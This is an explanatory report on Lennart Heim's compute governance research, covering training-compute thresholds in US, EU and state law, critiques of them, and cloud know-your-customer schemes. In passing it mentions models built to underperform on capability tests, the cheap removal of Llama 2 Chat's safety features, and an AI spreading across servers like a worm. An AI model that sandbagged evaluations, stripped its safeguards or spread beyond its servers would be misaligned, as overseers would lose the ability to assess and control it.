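# Lennart Heim's research on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI

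## What did Lennart Heim study at GovAI, and why computing power?

Lennart Heim is a computer engineer by training who works on AI policy. He studies compute governance, the idea that governments can observe, steer or restrict AI development through the computing power it needs. He did much of this work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation in Oxford. GovAI started in 2018 as part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in 2021.

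Heim was already taking this approach in August 2022, in a submission to the UK's Future of Compute Review, a government inquiry into the country's computing needs. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, reasoned that models trained with more computing power tend to perform better, and that better models can do more good and more harm. The amount of computing power used to train a model could therefore be a rough guide to how much care its developers should take. If the UK set up a fund to give researchers computing time, they argued, larger grants should come with stricter review of how the researchers would foresee and prevent risks. The finished Review did not address responsible use, which GovAI called "a significant missed opportunity" in a response listed among Heim's publications on its *Lennart Heim* page.

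Over the next two years, Heim and his co-authors wrote about legal thresholds for training, identity checks by cloud companies and export controls on AI chips. The exact date he left GovAI is unclear. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* says he worked at RAND, an American research institute, from January 2024 to December 2025, but a March 2024 paper on cloud companies and an August 2024 paper on training thresholds list GovAI as his affiliation. GovAI lists him as an adjunct fellow, so the two roles probably overlapped.

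### Compute, FLOP and FLOP/s

"Compute" means the computing power and hardware that developers use to train and run AI models. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A FLOP count measures the total calculation a job took, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip works. People often confuse the two. In a June 2023 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim said he had been fighting with newspapers about the confusion.

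An NVIDIA A100, a chip built for AI work in data centres, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 at top speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to an estimate that Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. One A100 would need more than 100,000 weeks at top speed to do that much computation, and chips in real training runs work well below top speed. Developers who want such a model within months have to link many thousands of chips together, and most of the argument for compute governance depends on this physical requirement.

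### Why compute and not something else

The February 2024 report by Sastry, Heim and colleagues is the fullest statement of that argument. Heim is one of its three corresponding authors, and five of its nineteen authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary that Heim, Anderljung and colleagues wrote for GovAI, calls suspicion of bias towards AI developers "healthy" and adds that no author necessarily endorsed every statement. OpenAI would have to obey rules on very large training runs, but such rules can also keep newcomers out, an objection that Sastry, Heim and colleagues note in the report.

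The report's argument holds only if compute matters a great deal to what AI can do and governments can control compute.

For the first, Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the amount of computation a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more to buy or rent chips. They had good reason to, because a model's error on its training task falls along a smooth and predictable curve as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. (Particular abilities are harder to predict and can appear suddenly.) The most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier models, therefore come from the few developers who can afford enormous clusters of chips.

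Most product law deals with harmful use, and Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI too, but they think such rules are not enough on their own. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, and copies spread through downloads or theft. Some harms also don't require wide release. A single query could produce a dangerous pathogen design, and a company can run a risky model internally without selling it. If this is right, regulators who wait until training is over have missed their best chance to control the model. They need to monitor some input to training, which could be data, algorithms, skilled people or compute.

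Compute is the easiest of these to detect. Amazon's cloud business had announced a cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, the A100's successor, which by the report's calculation would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, storage and networking. Only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Spotting a data centre shows who could train a large model but reveals little about what the machines inside are doing, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers. A determined state could also hide one underground, though this would be expensive.

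Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip in use for one job is also unavailable for others. A published algorithm has neither property. Heim said in the podcast that he can copy an algorithm with two keystrokes. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Computing power is also *quantifiable*. An inspector can count chips, look up their speed, memory and connections, and work out the largest model their owner could have trained in a given time. Data is harder to quantify because its size is easy to measure but there is no agreed measure of its quality. Heim's example was that 700 gigabytes of Wikipedia and 700 gigabytes of Reddit are worth very different amounts to a developer. Skilled people are even harder to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit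 how closely a government may track them.

Finally, computing power comes from a *concentrated supply chain*. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, uses them to make the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI runs. A government that wants to attach conditions to AI chips therefore has to win over only a few firms in a few countries.

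Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate no other input "high" on any. They based these ratings on judgement rather than a formula, but the ranking is hard to dispute. Some of the properties are more secure than others, though. In Wiblin and Harris, Heim called excludability and quantifiability "fundamental features" of compute, but described the supply chain as a "state of affairs" that could change. Chips will always be countable, but counting them would be much more work if twenty firms in ten countries made them.

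### What governments could do with it

The report sorts the possible uses of compute in governing AI into visibility (seeing who develops AI), allocation (changing who gets compute) and enforcement (ensuring rules are followed). Its authors disagree widely about which of their examples, if any, would be a good idea.

For *visibility*, one option is an international chip registry. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of a cutting-edge AI chip to a ledger, which auditors could use to find missing chips. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to remove, and how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip was an open question. The authors worry less about unregistered "ghost chips", since hardly anyone can build a factory capable of making them. A registry shows who owns chips but not who rents them, so cloud companies would identify renters through know-your-customer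 checks.

The boldest example of *allocation* is a compute reserve. A government, or several together, would buy most of the leading AI chips at market price, then resell them or lease time on them at a rate chosen to set the pace of AI development. If its managers judged that society was adapting too slowly, the reserve might fill only half of each order from the past six months and hold back the other half for at least six more. Because the reserve would buy chips rather than cap their production, chipmakers would keep their incentive to build factories. But the scheme would cost a huge amount, its stock would lose value as newer chips appeared, and whoever ran it would have a great deal of power. US export controls on chips already allocate compute more crudely, by denying it to whole countries.

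For *enforcement*, chipmakers could limit how chips communicate. A chip would exchange data at full speed within a small, pre-approved group and only slowly with chips outside it. A customer could do plenty of useful work with the group but could not efficiently connect thousands of chips to train a frontier model. Heim and colleagues noted in their summary that no such chip existed. Sastry and colleagues warn that a badly chosen limit would hamper unrelated work, and they describe this family of hardware mechanisms as "highly speculative".

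Heim was cautious about it in the podcast too. He said policymakers love hardware solutions, and he kept having to tell them that hardware is not secure. His example was the iPhone, which took years of attack and repair to become as safe as it is. He preferred to keep chips in well-run cloud data centres, where customers never touch the machines and the operator can cut off access at any moment. A government has far less control over a chip once it has left the country.

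### What could go wrong

Sastry and colleagues call compute governance "a double-edged sword", and they spend many pages on the second edge.

Compute governance can harm privacy, because reports on how customers use computers can expose personal information and trade secrets. A regulator that held the details of every frontier training run would be a prime target for spies, and staff who left it for a company could also take valuable knowledge with them.

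They worry at least as much about concentrated power. A regulator with authority over large clusters has power over a scarce economic and political resource. Companies may try to capture the regulator, and an oppressive government could use the same authority to suppress dissent. Hackers could also hijack a remote off switch built into chips.

Rules based on computing power can also be poorly targeted. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of GPT-4's total or less. A rule strict enough to cover a dangerous biological model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Changes made after training can escape a compute rule altogether. For example, one group removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single GPU. Buyers who cannot get chips also have a strong incentive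 to smuggle them, rent them abroad or help build a rival supply chain. If the rival chain succeeds, supply will no longer be concentrated enough to control.

The main answer from Heim and his co-authors is to keep the scope narrow. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all advanced chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They also argue that only large companies would ever reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI (Executive Order 14110), because renting that much compute would cost "no less than $100 million". This understates the cost. The inputs in their footnote (an H100 at 990 trillion FLOP/s, 30% of that speed in practice, $5.60 per chip-hour) give about $100 million for GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and more than $500 million for 10^26.

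A narrow rule would therefore leave ordinary users alone, at least while gaming chips remain impractical for frontier training. It would do much less about concentrated power, since the few clusters it still covers are the ones worth controlling. The authors propose the usual restraints on officials to address this, such as public consultation on rules, protection for whistleblowers and limits on what a regulator may ask. They would also review every threshold and list at least once a year, and use advance controls only for harms so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards.

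### How long the lever might last

A deeper difficulty is that any given AI capability keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of what follows from this. A developer spends an amount of money *i*. The state of hardware, *f_h*, turns the money into a number of operations, and the state of algorithms, *f_a*, turns the operations into performance *p*:

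p = f_a(f_h(i))

The amount of computation per dollar from AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a standard image-recognition result every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, those rates halve the cost of achieving that result about every six and a half months, or cut it roughly 160-fold in four years. The observed fall was similar. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

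Cheaper training lets more people afford a given level of performance, which is called the *access effect*. It also raises the performance that a fixed budget buys, for the biggest spenders as much as for anyone, which is called the *performance effect*. Pilz and colleagues picture a leading company, a mid-sized firm and an individual, each with a constant budget and none yet able to afford some capability X. As efficiency improves, the leading company gets X first, then the firm, then the individual. By the time the individual has X, the leading company has something much stronger.

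In practice, the lead can be larger or smaller than in this simplified picture. Leading developers increase their budgets and keep their best algorithms secret, which widens their lead. But they also sometimes publish a model's parameters or have them stolen, and then everyone has X at once. Performance on some tasks also reaches a ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader has had almost no room to improve and others could catch up.

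How long compute governance stays effective depends on the type of risk. If the worst risks always come from the most capable models of the day, governments can keep addressing them by overseeing the largest clusters, as long as more compute keeps producing more capability. If the worry is a fixed capability, such as help in designing a pathogen, this oversight only delays the day when many people have it. Pilz and colleagues accept this, and say that such oversight addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want governments to use that time to require leading developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, tighten controls on laboratory equipment and DNA synthesis, and use the leaders' stronger models for defence. Defence may fail in some fields, since even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed by a weaker one.

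Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, told Heim he thought that, on 2023 trends, people would be able to train really dangerous models on home computers in about ten years, and rules about giant data centres would then be of little use. Heim did not dispute the direction of these trends. He estimated that better hardware alone would make a given training run ten times cheaper in six to eight years, and better algorithms alone in perhaps two to four. But developers were doubling their training compute every six months, which outpaced both improvements, so the gap between home computers and what the most advanced models required was growing, even as home computers became able to train models with older capabilities.

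Heim said that stopping access forever was a very high burden for AI governance to meet. Compute governance could delay it by some years, but defences would then be needed. Governments and large companies would have better models than criminals or terrorists, and would use them to detect and block attacks. Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" fighting at speeds that no human could follow. Heim said that this might happen, or the work might stay more manual, but he did not know. He expected that most people would not want to misuse such systems, and thought that defensive models might then be enough if data centres were also well monitored. He also wanted a "big red off switch" for data centres in case an AI system spread from server to server like a computer worm, though no operator wants one because operators compete on staying online.

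## Can training compute show which AI models need scrutiny?

By the summer of 2024, the US and the EU had each chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which an AI developer had legal duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act set it at 10^25. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Leonie Koessler, a GovAI colleague, concluded that such thresholds are a good way to decide which models to examine but a poor way to decide what to do about them.

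### From compute to risk

Their case starts from a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute have a lower *loss*, or prediction error, and models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage, partly because people can misuse them for worse things and partly because more people rely on them, so their failures matter more.

All of these links are loose. Abilities can appear suddenly even while loss falls smoothly, and on some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones. How much risk a capability poses also depends on things outside the model, such as whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, how many people want to cause harm, and how well institutions cope with an emergency. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

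This is why they want the threshold to be a first filter. A developer that crosses it should notify the regulator, test the model for dangerous capabilities and assess its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the law requires. Regulators could ask for a few precautions at the threshold itself, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, but a developer should be able to drop them if its model proves safe enough.

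Other fields already use crude filters like this. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates for society. Having that many users makes a platform worth checking but doesn't show that it is harmful. Heim and Koessler also think that most AI rules should ignore compute entirely, because a biased hiring tool or a breach of copyright is a problem however much compute was used to train the model.

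### Why not use a better measure?

Heim and Koessler credit training compute with six useful features. The first, that it tracks risk, is the one critics dispute most. The others are practical:

- It is easy to measure, since a developer can calculate it from the model's design or from hardware use.
- It is hard to dodge, because a developer who cuts compute without improving its algorithms gets a weaker model.
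- Developers can estimate it before training starts.
- Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design or data.
- It tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms and academics.

To illustrate the last point, they estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They assume $1.80 per H100 chip-hour, which they call "rather optimistic", and leave out the cost of staff and earlier experiments. The estimate is also optimistic in implying that the chips run at about 72% of their top 16-bit speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s, when 20% to 60% is typical. At 30%, the larger run would cost about $170 million, although training in a lower-precision number format would reduce this.

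Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk than training compute, but they fail most of the practical requirements. They can't be run until the model exists, which is too late for a regulator who wants to know about it beforehand. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, and a developer can choose flattering tests or build a model that underperforms on purpose. Another option is *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. But researchers don't agree on how to measure it, and outsiders would need a company's secrets to check it. Heim and Koessler would therefore use training compute first and capability tests second.

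### The American and European lines

Executive Order 14110 mainly required developers to give the government information. They had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones, and describe how they protected the model's parameters. They also had to share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The order did not itself require red-teaming, but a developer with no results to report would have looked careless. The threshold was lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

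Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category.

As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general US threshold, though one model had probably crossed the lower US threshold for biological models. The EU threshold covered Inflection-2, based on compute reported by its developer, and GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5, based on outside estimates. It may have covered a handful of others. The general US threshold was therefore a way to catch future models trained with more compute than any that existed, while the EU threshold also covered the best current models.

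Neither threshold can stay right for long, and it isn't obvious whether it should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach any given capability, so a regulator worried about that capability should lower the threshold. But the access effect also lets more developers exceed any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Regulators might also raise it after learning that the models it covers are harmless. Heim and Koessler list these considerations without choosing between them, and recommend that officials re-examine the threshold at least every few months.

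### Sara Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in July 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, called these thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Much of Hooker's evidence is about small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. She attributes such results to better data, better fine-tuning and extra computation when a model answers. If these factors matter increasingly, a compute threshold will miss dangerous small models and burden harmless large ones.

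The comparisons are weaker than they look because they use parameter counts, and training compute also depends on how much data a model sees. A small model trained on a lot of text can use far more compute than its size suggests. None of these models was at the frontier either. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds, grants that small models sometimes outperform larger ones but points out that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

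Hooker also makes objections that don't depend on these examples. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. The rules left so much undefined about how to count operations that developers could game them. The US threshold covered no model in use, although models in use were already causing harm. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on her essay, adds that thresholds could draw safety staff away from these harms. Cohere has a commercial interest, since it makes some of the smaller models that Hooker praised. Hooker would prefer a threshold that moves automatically with each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk.

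Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raises some relevant challenges but "lacks nuance" about what compute thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. They agree with her that compute is a crude proxy, and even cite her on this point, but they disagree about what a crude proxy can justify. If exceeding a threshold triggers only a notification and some tests, wrongly including a harmless model is a fairly minor error.

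The reply works less well for dangerous models that stay below the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler say only that the relationship between compute and risk will probably change gradually. EU law partly addresses this, since the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, though someone has to notice the model first.

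Hooker was right about the problem of measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that there was no standard method, but thought the details were "not critical" because developers were quadrupling their training compute every year. A year later, Heim co-wrote a 60-page study mostly about those details.

### What counts as training?

Developers create a general model in pre-training and then refine it in post-training, for example by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for good answers. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training. Scaling laws describe pre-training, they said, and it would be impractical to recount every time someone fine-tunes a model. Post-training was also small. It usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the general-purpose models they knew of. (Swift,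 a small robotics model, was an exception at about 200%.)

The 1% figure fits ordinary fine-tuning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimated that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 operations to fine-tune its largest Llama 3 model. That is about 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 it used for pre-training.

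Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, shifted the balance of compute towards post-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's total compute for post-training, or roughly 25% of the pre-training compute, which is well above Heim and Koessler's maximum. R1 is only one model, and in 2025 no other leading developer of reasoning models had published comparable detail. Still, Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

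Leaving out post-training on this scale would rarely change which models a threshold covers. An extra 25% takes a model over the threshold only if pre-training has already used at least 80% of the compute needed to reach it. The more serious problem is that post-training can improve a model far more than its compute suggests. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and suggested that regulators allow a margin of about tenfold for future improvements. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. Small models improved in this way still seem to lack the broader reasoning ability of large ones.

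Erben and colleagues reversed the advice to count only pre-training. They would count all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, plus any that produces training material specific to that model. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move in the practice games it trained on, and only about 10^11 to learn from that move. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of that computation.

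Developers would not count compute used for failed experiments or for generating *synthetic data* (text written by another AI model) that they could reuse elsewhere. Excluding this data is hard to reconcile with the EU AI Act, whose recitals (explanatory notes) list synthetic data generation among the things to count. Developers could also skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute. DeepSeek's post-training would be right at that threshold.

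The study asks developers to calculate the total in two ways. The first multiplies the number of chips *N*, their top speed *H*, the length of training *L* and the share of top speed achieved *U*:

C = N × H × L × U

The second uses the number of active parameters *P* and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data *D*:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, the second formula gives about 2.4 × 10^12 operations per token. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest taking the geometric mean of the two estimates and investigating when the gap is large. An error of 40% matters little when the American and European thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

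### Compute spent on answers

Running a trained model to produce answers, called *inference*, also uses compute. Neither Heim's 2024 advice nor the 2025 study counts inference after release. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about one to four between training and inference compute, and predicts that inference's share will grow.

A ratio like this probably reflects how many people use AI more than how dangerous a single answer can be. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, explains that one request takes far less compute than training, but requests from hundreds of millions of users can together take far more. The important figure for a threshold is how much better a model gets when it works longer on one problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a hypothetical capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers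 in one pass, but only 10^24 if it can reason for longer or try many times. The second model would fall below both the American and the European thresholds.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute as a better estimate of capability. This would be awkward as a legal test because a regulator can't know before release how much inference compute people will use, and anyone who holds a copy of the model can use more later.

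Erben and colleagues leave inference out because they expect it to happen "downstream", after the developer has finished. This is unconvincing for companies that run their own reasoning models and largely control how long the reasoning lasts. Heim and Koessler's paper supports a better defence. They say evaluators should test a model with its enhancements switched on, so the tests would capture the effects of long reasoning in models above the threshold. Models below it would not get these tests, so Hooker's objection about small models still applies to them.

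### How many models would cross the line?

A filter also has to leave regulators with a manageable amount of work. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give median forecasts that 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have exceeded 10^26. They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year, so any fixed threshold would cover more and more developers.

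Near-term forecasts have been very uncertain. Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. They still recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the number twice a year. A threshold could also move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run, but leading companies might then time their disclosures to shift it.

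This settles the question that Heim and Koessler had left open, but the threshold would rise with the frontier and no longer correspond to any fixed capability. Once cheaper models can do what worried regulators a few years earlier, the Commission would have to designate them individually or rely on other laws.

Erben and colleagues also write that the approach would fail altogether if developers kept reusing the same pre-trained models and greatly improved them with post-training that used little compute, because capability would then rise while compute hardly did. They saw no sign of this in 2025, and pointed to the continued growth of training compute. That growth shows that developers still find large training runs worth paying for, but not that compute still separates dangerous models from safe ones. Erben and colleagues themselves say that the correlation between pre-training compute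 and capability has weakened.

### The law in late 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before its general threshold had much effect. The EU threshold is still 10^25. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives a lower threshold of 10^23. Above it, a model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose, and its developer has basic duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. Duties for new models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers began in August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

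The EU total includes fine-tuning and synthetic data as well as pre-training, contrary to Heim and Koessler's advice. An annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explains how to measure compute by hardware use and by model architecture, much like the two formulas above. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it should use a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. Post-training that used about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, as DeepSeek R1's did, would use less than a third of the original compute. On this test alone, a company could therefore turn another firm's model into a reasoning model without taking on a provider's duties.

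California took longer to settle on a threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that used one, and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group wrote, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and urged lawmakers to make both the numbers and the metrics easy to change. Newsom then signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

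New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

Like Heim and Koessler's proposal, these laws use compute to select models and then apply other tests or duties, but they also count post-training compute, which Heim and Koessler advised ignoring. None of them counts inference compute, and *Beyond Training*, which compared the world's compute thresholds in September 2026, found no regime that attaches a duty to it. Developers may also stay below a threshold through *distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this can give comparable capabilities with much less compute. The EU relies on developers to report their own compute totals, and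 Erben and colleagues warn that some may under-report to avoid the extra duties.

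## What would cloud providers have to check and report?

A compute threshold only works if someone counts the operations, and the laws so far mostly rely on developers to count their own. But most AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which have separate figures because they bill by the *chip-hour* (one chip rented for one hour). Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government use those figures.

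Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim took the idea for these checks from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to verify a customer's identity and assess the risk the customer poses. They pointed out that no US cloud company had to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips, so a company that could not legally buy the chips could rent them. Microsoft and some AI researchers, including Heim, had already called for KYC checks in AI.

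### How the scheme would work

The government would first set a threshold near the training compute of the largest current models. Egan and Heim suggested the amount used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. Only a handful of models were that large in 2023, and their developers could afford the paperwork, since GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Officials would review the threshold regularly as algorithms and risks changed.

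A *compute provider*, a firm that offers large-scale computing power, would then add up each customer's chip-hours and convert them into operations. It would usually know about big customers in advance, because customers have to request thousands of scarce chips ahead of time and orders worth tens of millions of dollars go through a sales team, which may already check that the customer can pay. Egan and Heim also expected few borderline cases, because frontier developers use far more compute than everyone else. For customers whose use grows unpredictably, the provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without having passed the checks would lose access.

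The checks resemble those for a corporate bank account. The provider would ask for proof of incorporation, a registered address, and the names of directors and board members. It would also identify every *beneficial owner* (anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it) and record their date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. It would compare these details with official registries, and ask what the compute was for and whether the customer would sublet it.

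The government would also define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report customers who matched them. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs such as an unclear source of funding, a request for far more compute than the leading models need, and a place on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which exports of controlled items need a licence. Other signs concern links to a "country of concern", such as owners who live there, large flows of data to it, or a director affiliated with one of its research institutions. That last sign would also fit many ordinary scientists, so much depends on how officials use the reports. A report would not automatically end a customer's access.

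Providers would record which customers they had served or refused above the threshold, and cut off customers when the rules required it. Egan and Heim wanted the US to amend its export rules so that providers would need a licence to give above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List. If Congress or the White House later made safety standards mandatory, providers could check compliance at the same point.

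### An example in chip-hours

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the threshold is 10^26 operations and a customer rents 10,000 H100 chips around the clock. Each chip has a top speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s and there are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the threshold in chip-hours is:

10^26 ÷ (990 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 28 million

The customer uses 240,000 chip-hours a day and would reach 28 million in about 117 days. The 50% warning would come on day 59 and the 80% warning on day 94. If the threshold were GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, the customer would reach it in just over three weeks.

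However, the bill measures time, and chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they average 34% of top speed, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) assume in *Governing Through the Cloud*, the customer would have performed only about 3.4 × 10^25 operations by day 117 and would need 344 days to reach 10^26. Some of those operations would also go into experiments, and Egan and Heim say that a developer's total use could be two to four times the compute of the final training run. Together, these effects could make the bill overstate the compute used in the final training run by a factor of about 6 to 12.

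Chip-hours therefore give an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have done. If the calculation uses the chips' top speed for the right number format, a total below the threshold means the customer could not have trained a model above it on those chips, but a higher total doesn't prove that the customer trained one. Overcounting does little harm if the only result is an identity check, but it would matter much more if a law used the same total to decide who had to run safety tests.

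### Lessons from banking

From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim concluded that a regulator of compute providers should be willing to impose serious fines for deliberate violations. They also suggested paying whistleblowers, as US law on money laundering does.

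Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in one day, so some customers split larger sums between days or accounts, a practice called *structuring*. AI developers could similarly divide a project between accounts or cloud providers. A single provider can look for accounts that belong to the same customer, and probably already does, to stop people getting around its terms of service. To find a customer who uses several providers, competitors would have to share information, which US antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim asked for official guidance on what the law allows. They also mention *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

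Heim and colleagues later argued that structuring would be hard for AI developers. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few providers have enough chips. This is a good argument about models far above the threshold, but a model only slightly above it would need far fewer providers.

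Compliance in banking is also expensive, and financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on it in the US in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim expected a compute scheme to be much less burdensome, because it would cover a small number of customers at a few large companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. That is plausible if officials raise the threshold as models grow.

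### Beyond identity checks

Heim, Egan and six co-authors widened the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*, published in March 2024. They compared compute providers to airlines, which have to keep records on passengers, verify their identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. Similarly, providers could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and help enforce rules.

Providers already do some security and record-keeping. Their guards, locks and firewalls help protect a model's parameters from opportunistic thieves. Heim and colleagues consider these measures "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers, and suggest stricter security standards for any provider that can host frontier training. Providers also keep detailed usage records for billing and maintenance. After an accident, investigators could use these records to help work out who built the system.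 Heim and colleagues would leave most of the records with the provider unless a law or warrant required it to hand them over.

Verification requires more of the provider. For example, a customer might use enough compute for one reportable model but claim to have trained several smaller ones. The provider would check whether its machines' activity matched that claim, and refer the case to a regulator if it did not.

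A provider could refuse to rent out compute above the threshold until the customer proved it had notified the government, or it could stop a training run that broke the rules. Providers can easily close an account, but they can't yet block a particular model, because recognising it would require looking at the customer's code or data.

### What a provider can see

Cloud companies promise not to read their customers' data, and Heim and colleagues wanted a scheme that would let the companies keep this promise. They interviewed six commercial providers and studied privacy policies to find out what providers could learn without breaking it.

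| Information | What a provider can infer from it | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours billed | Whether large-scale training was possible, and the most compute it could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use, network traffic, how busy the chips are | Whether the job is probably training or inference, and a closer estimate of compute | Yes, but probably at a cost in performance |
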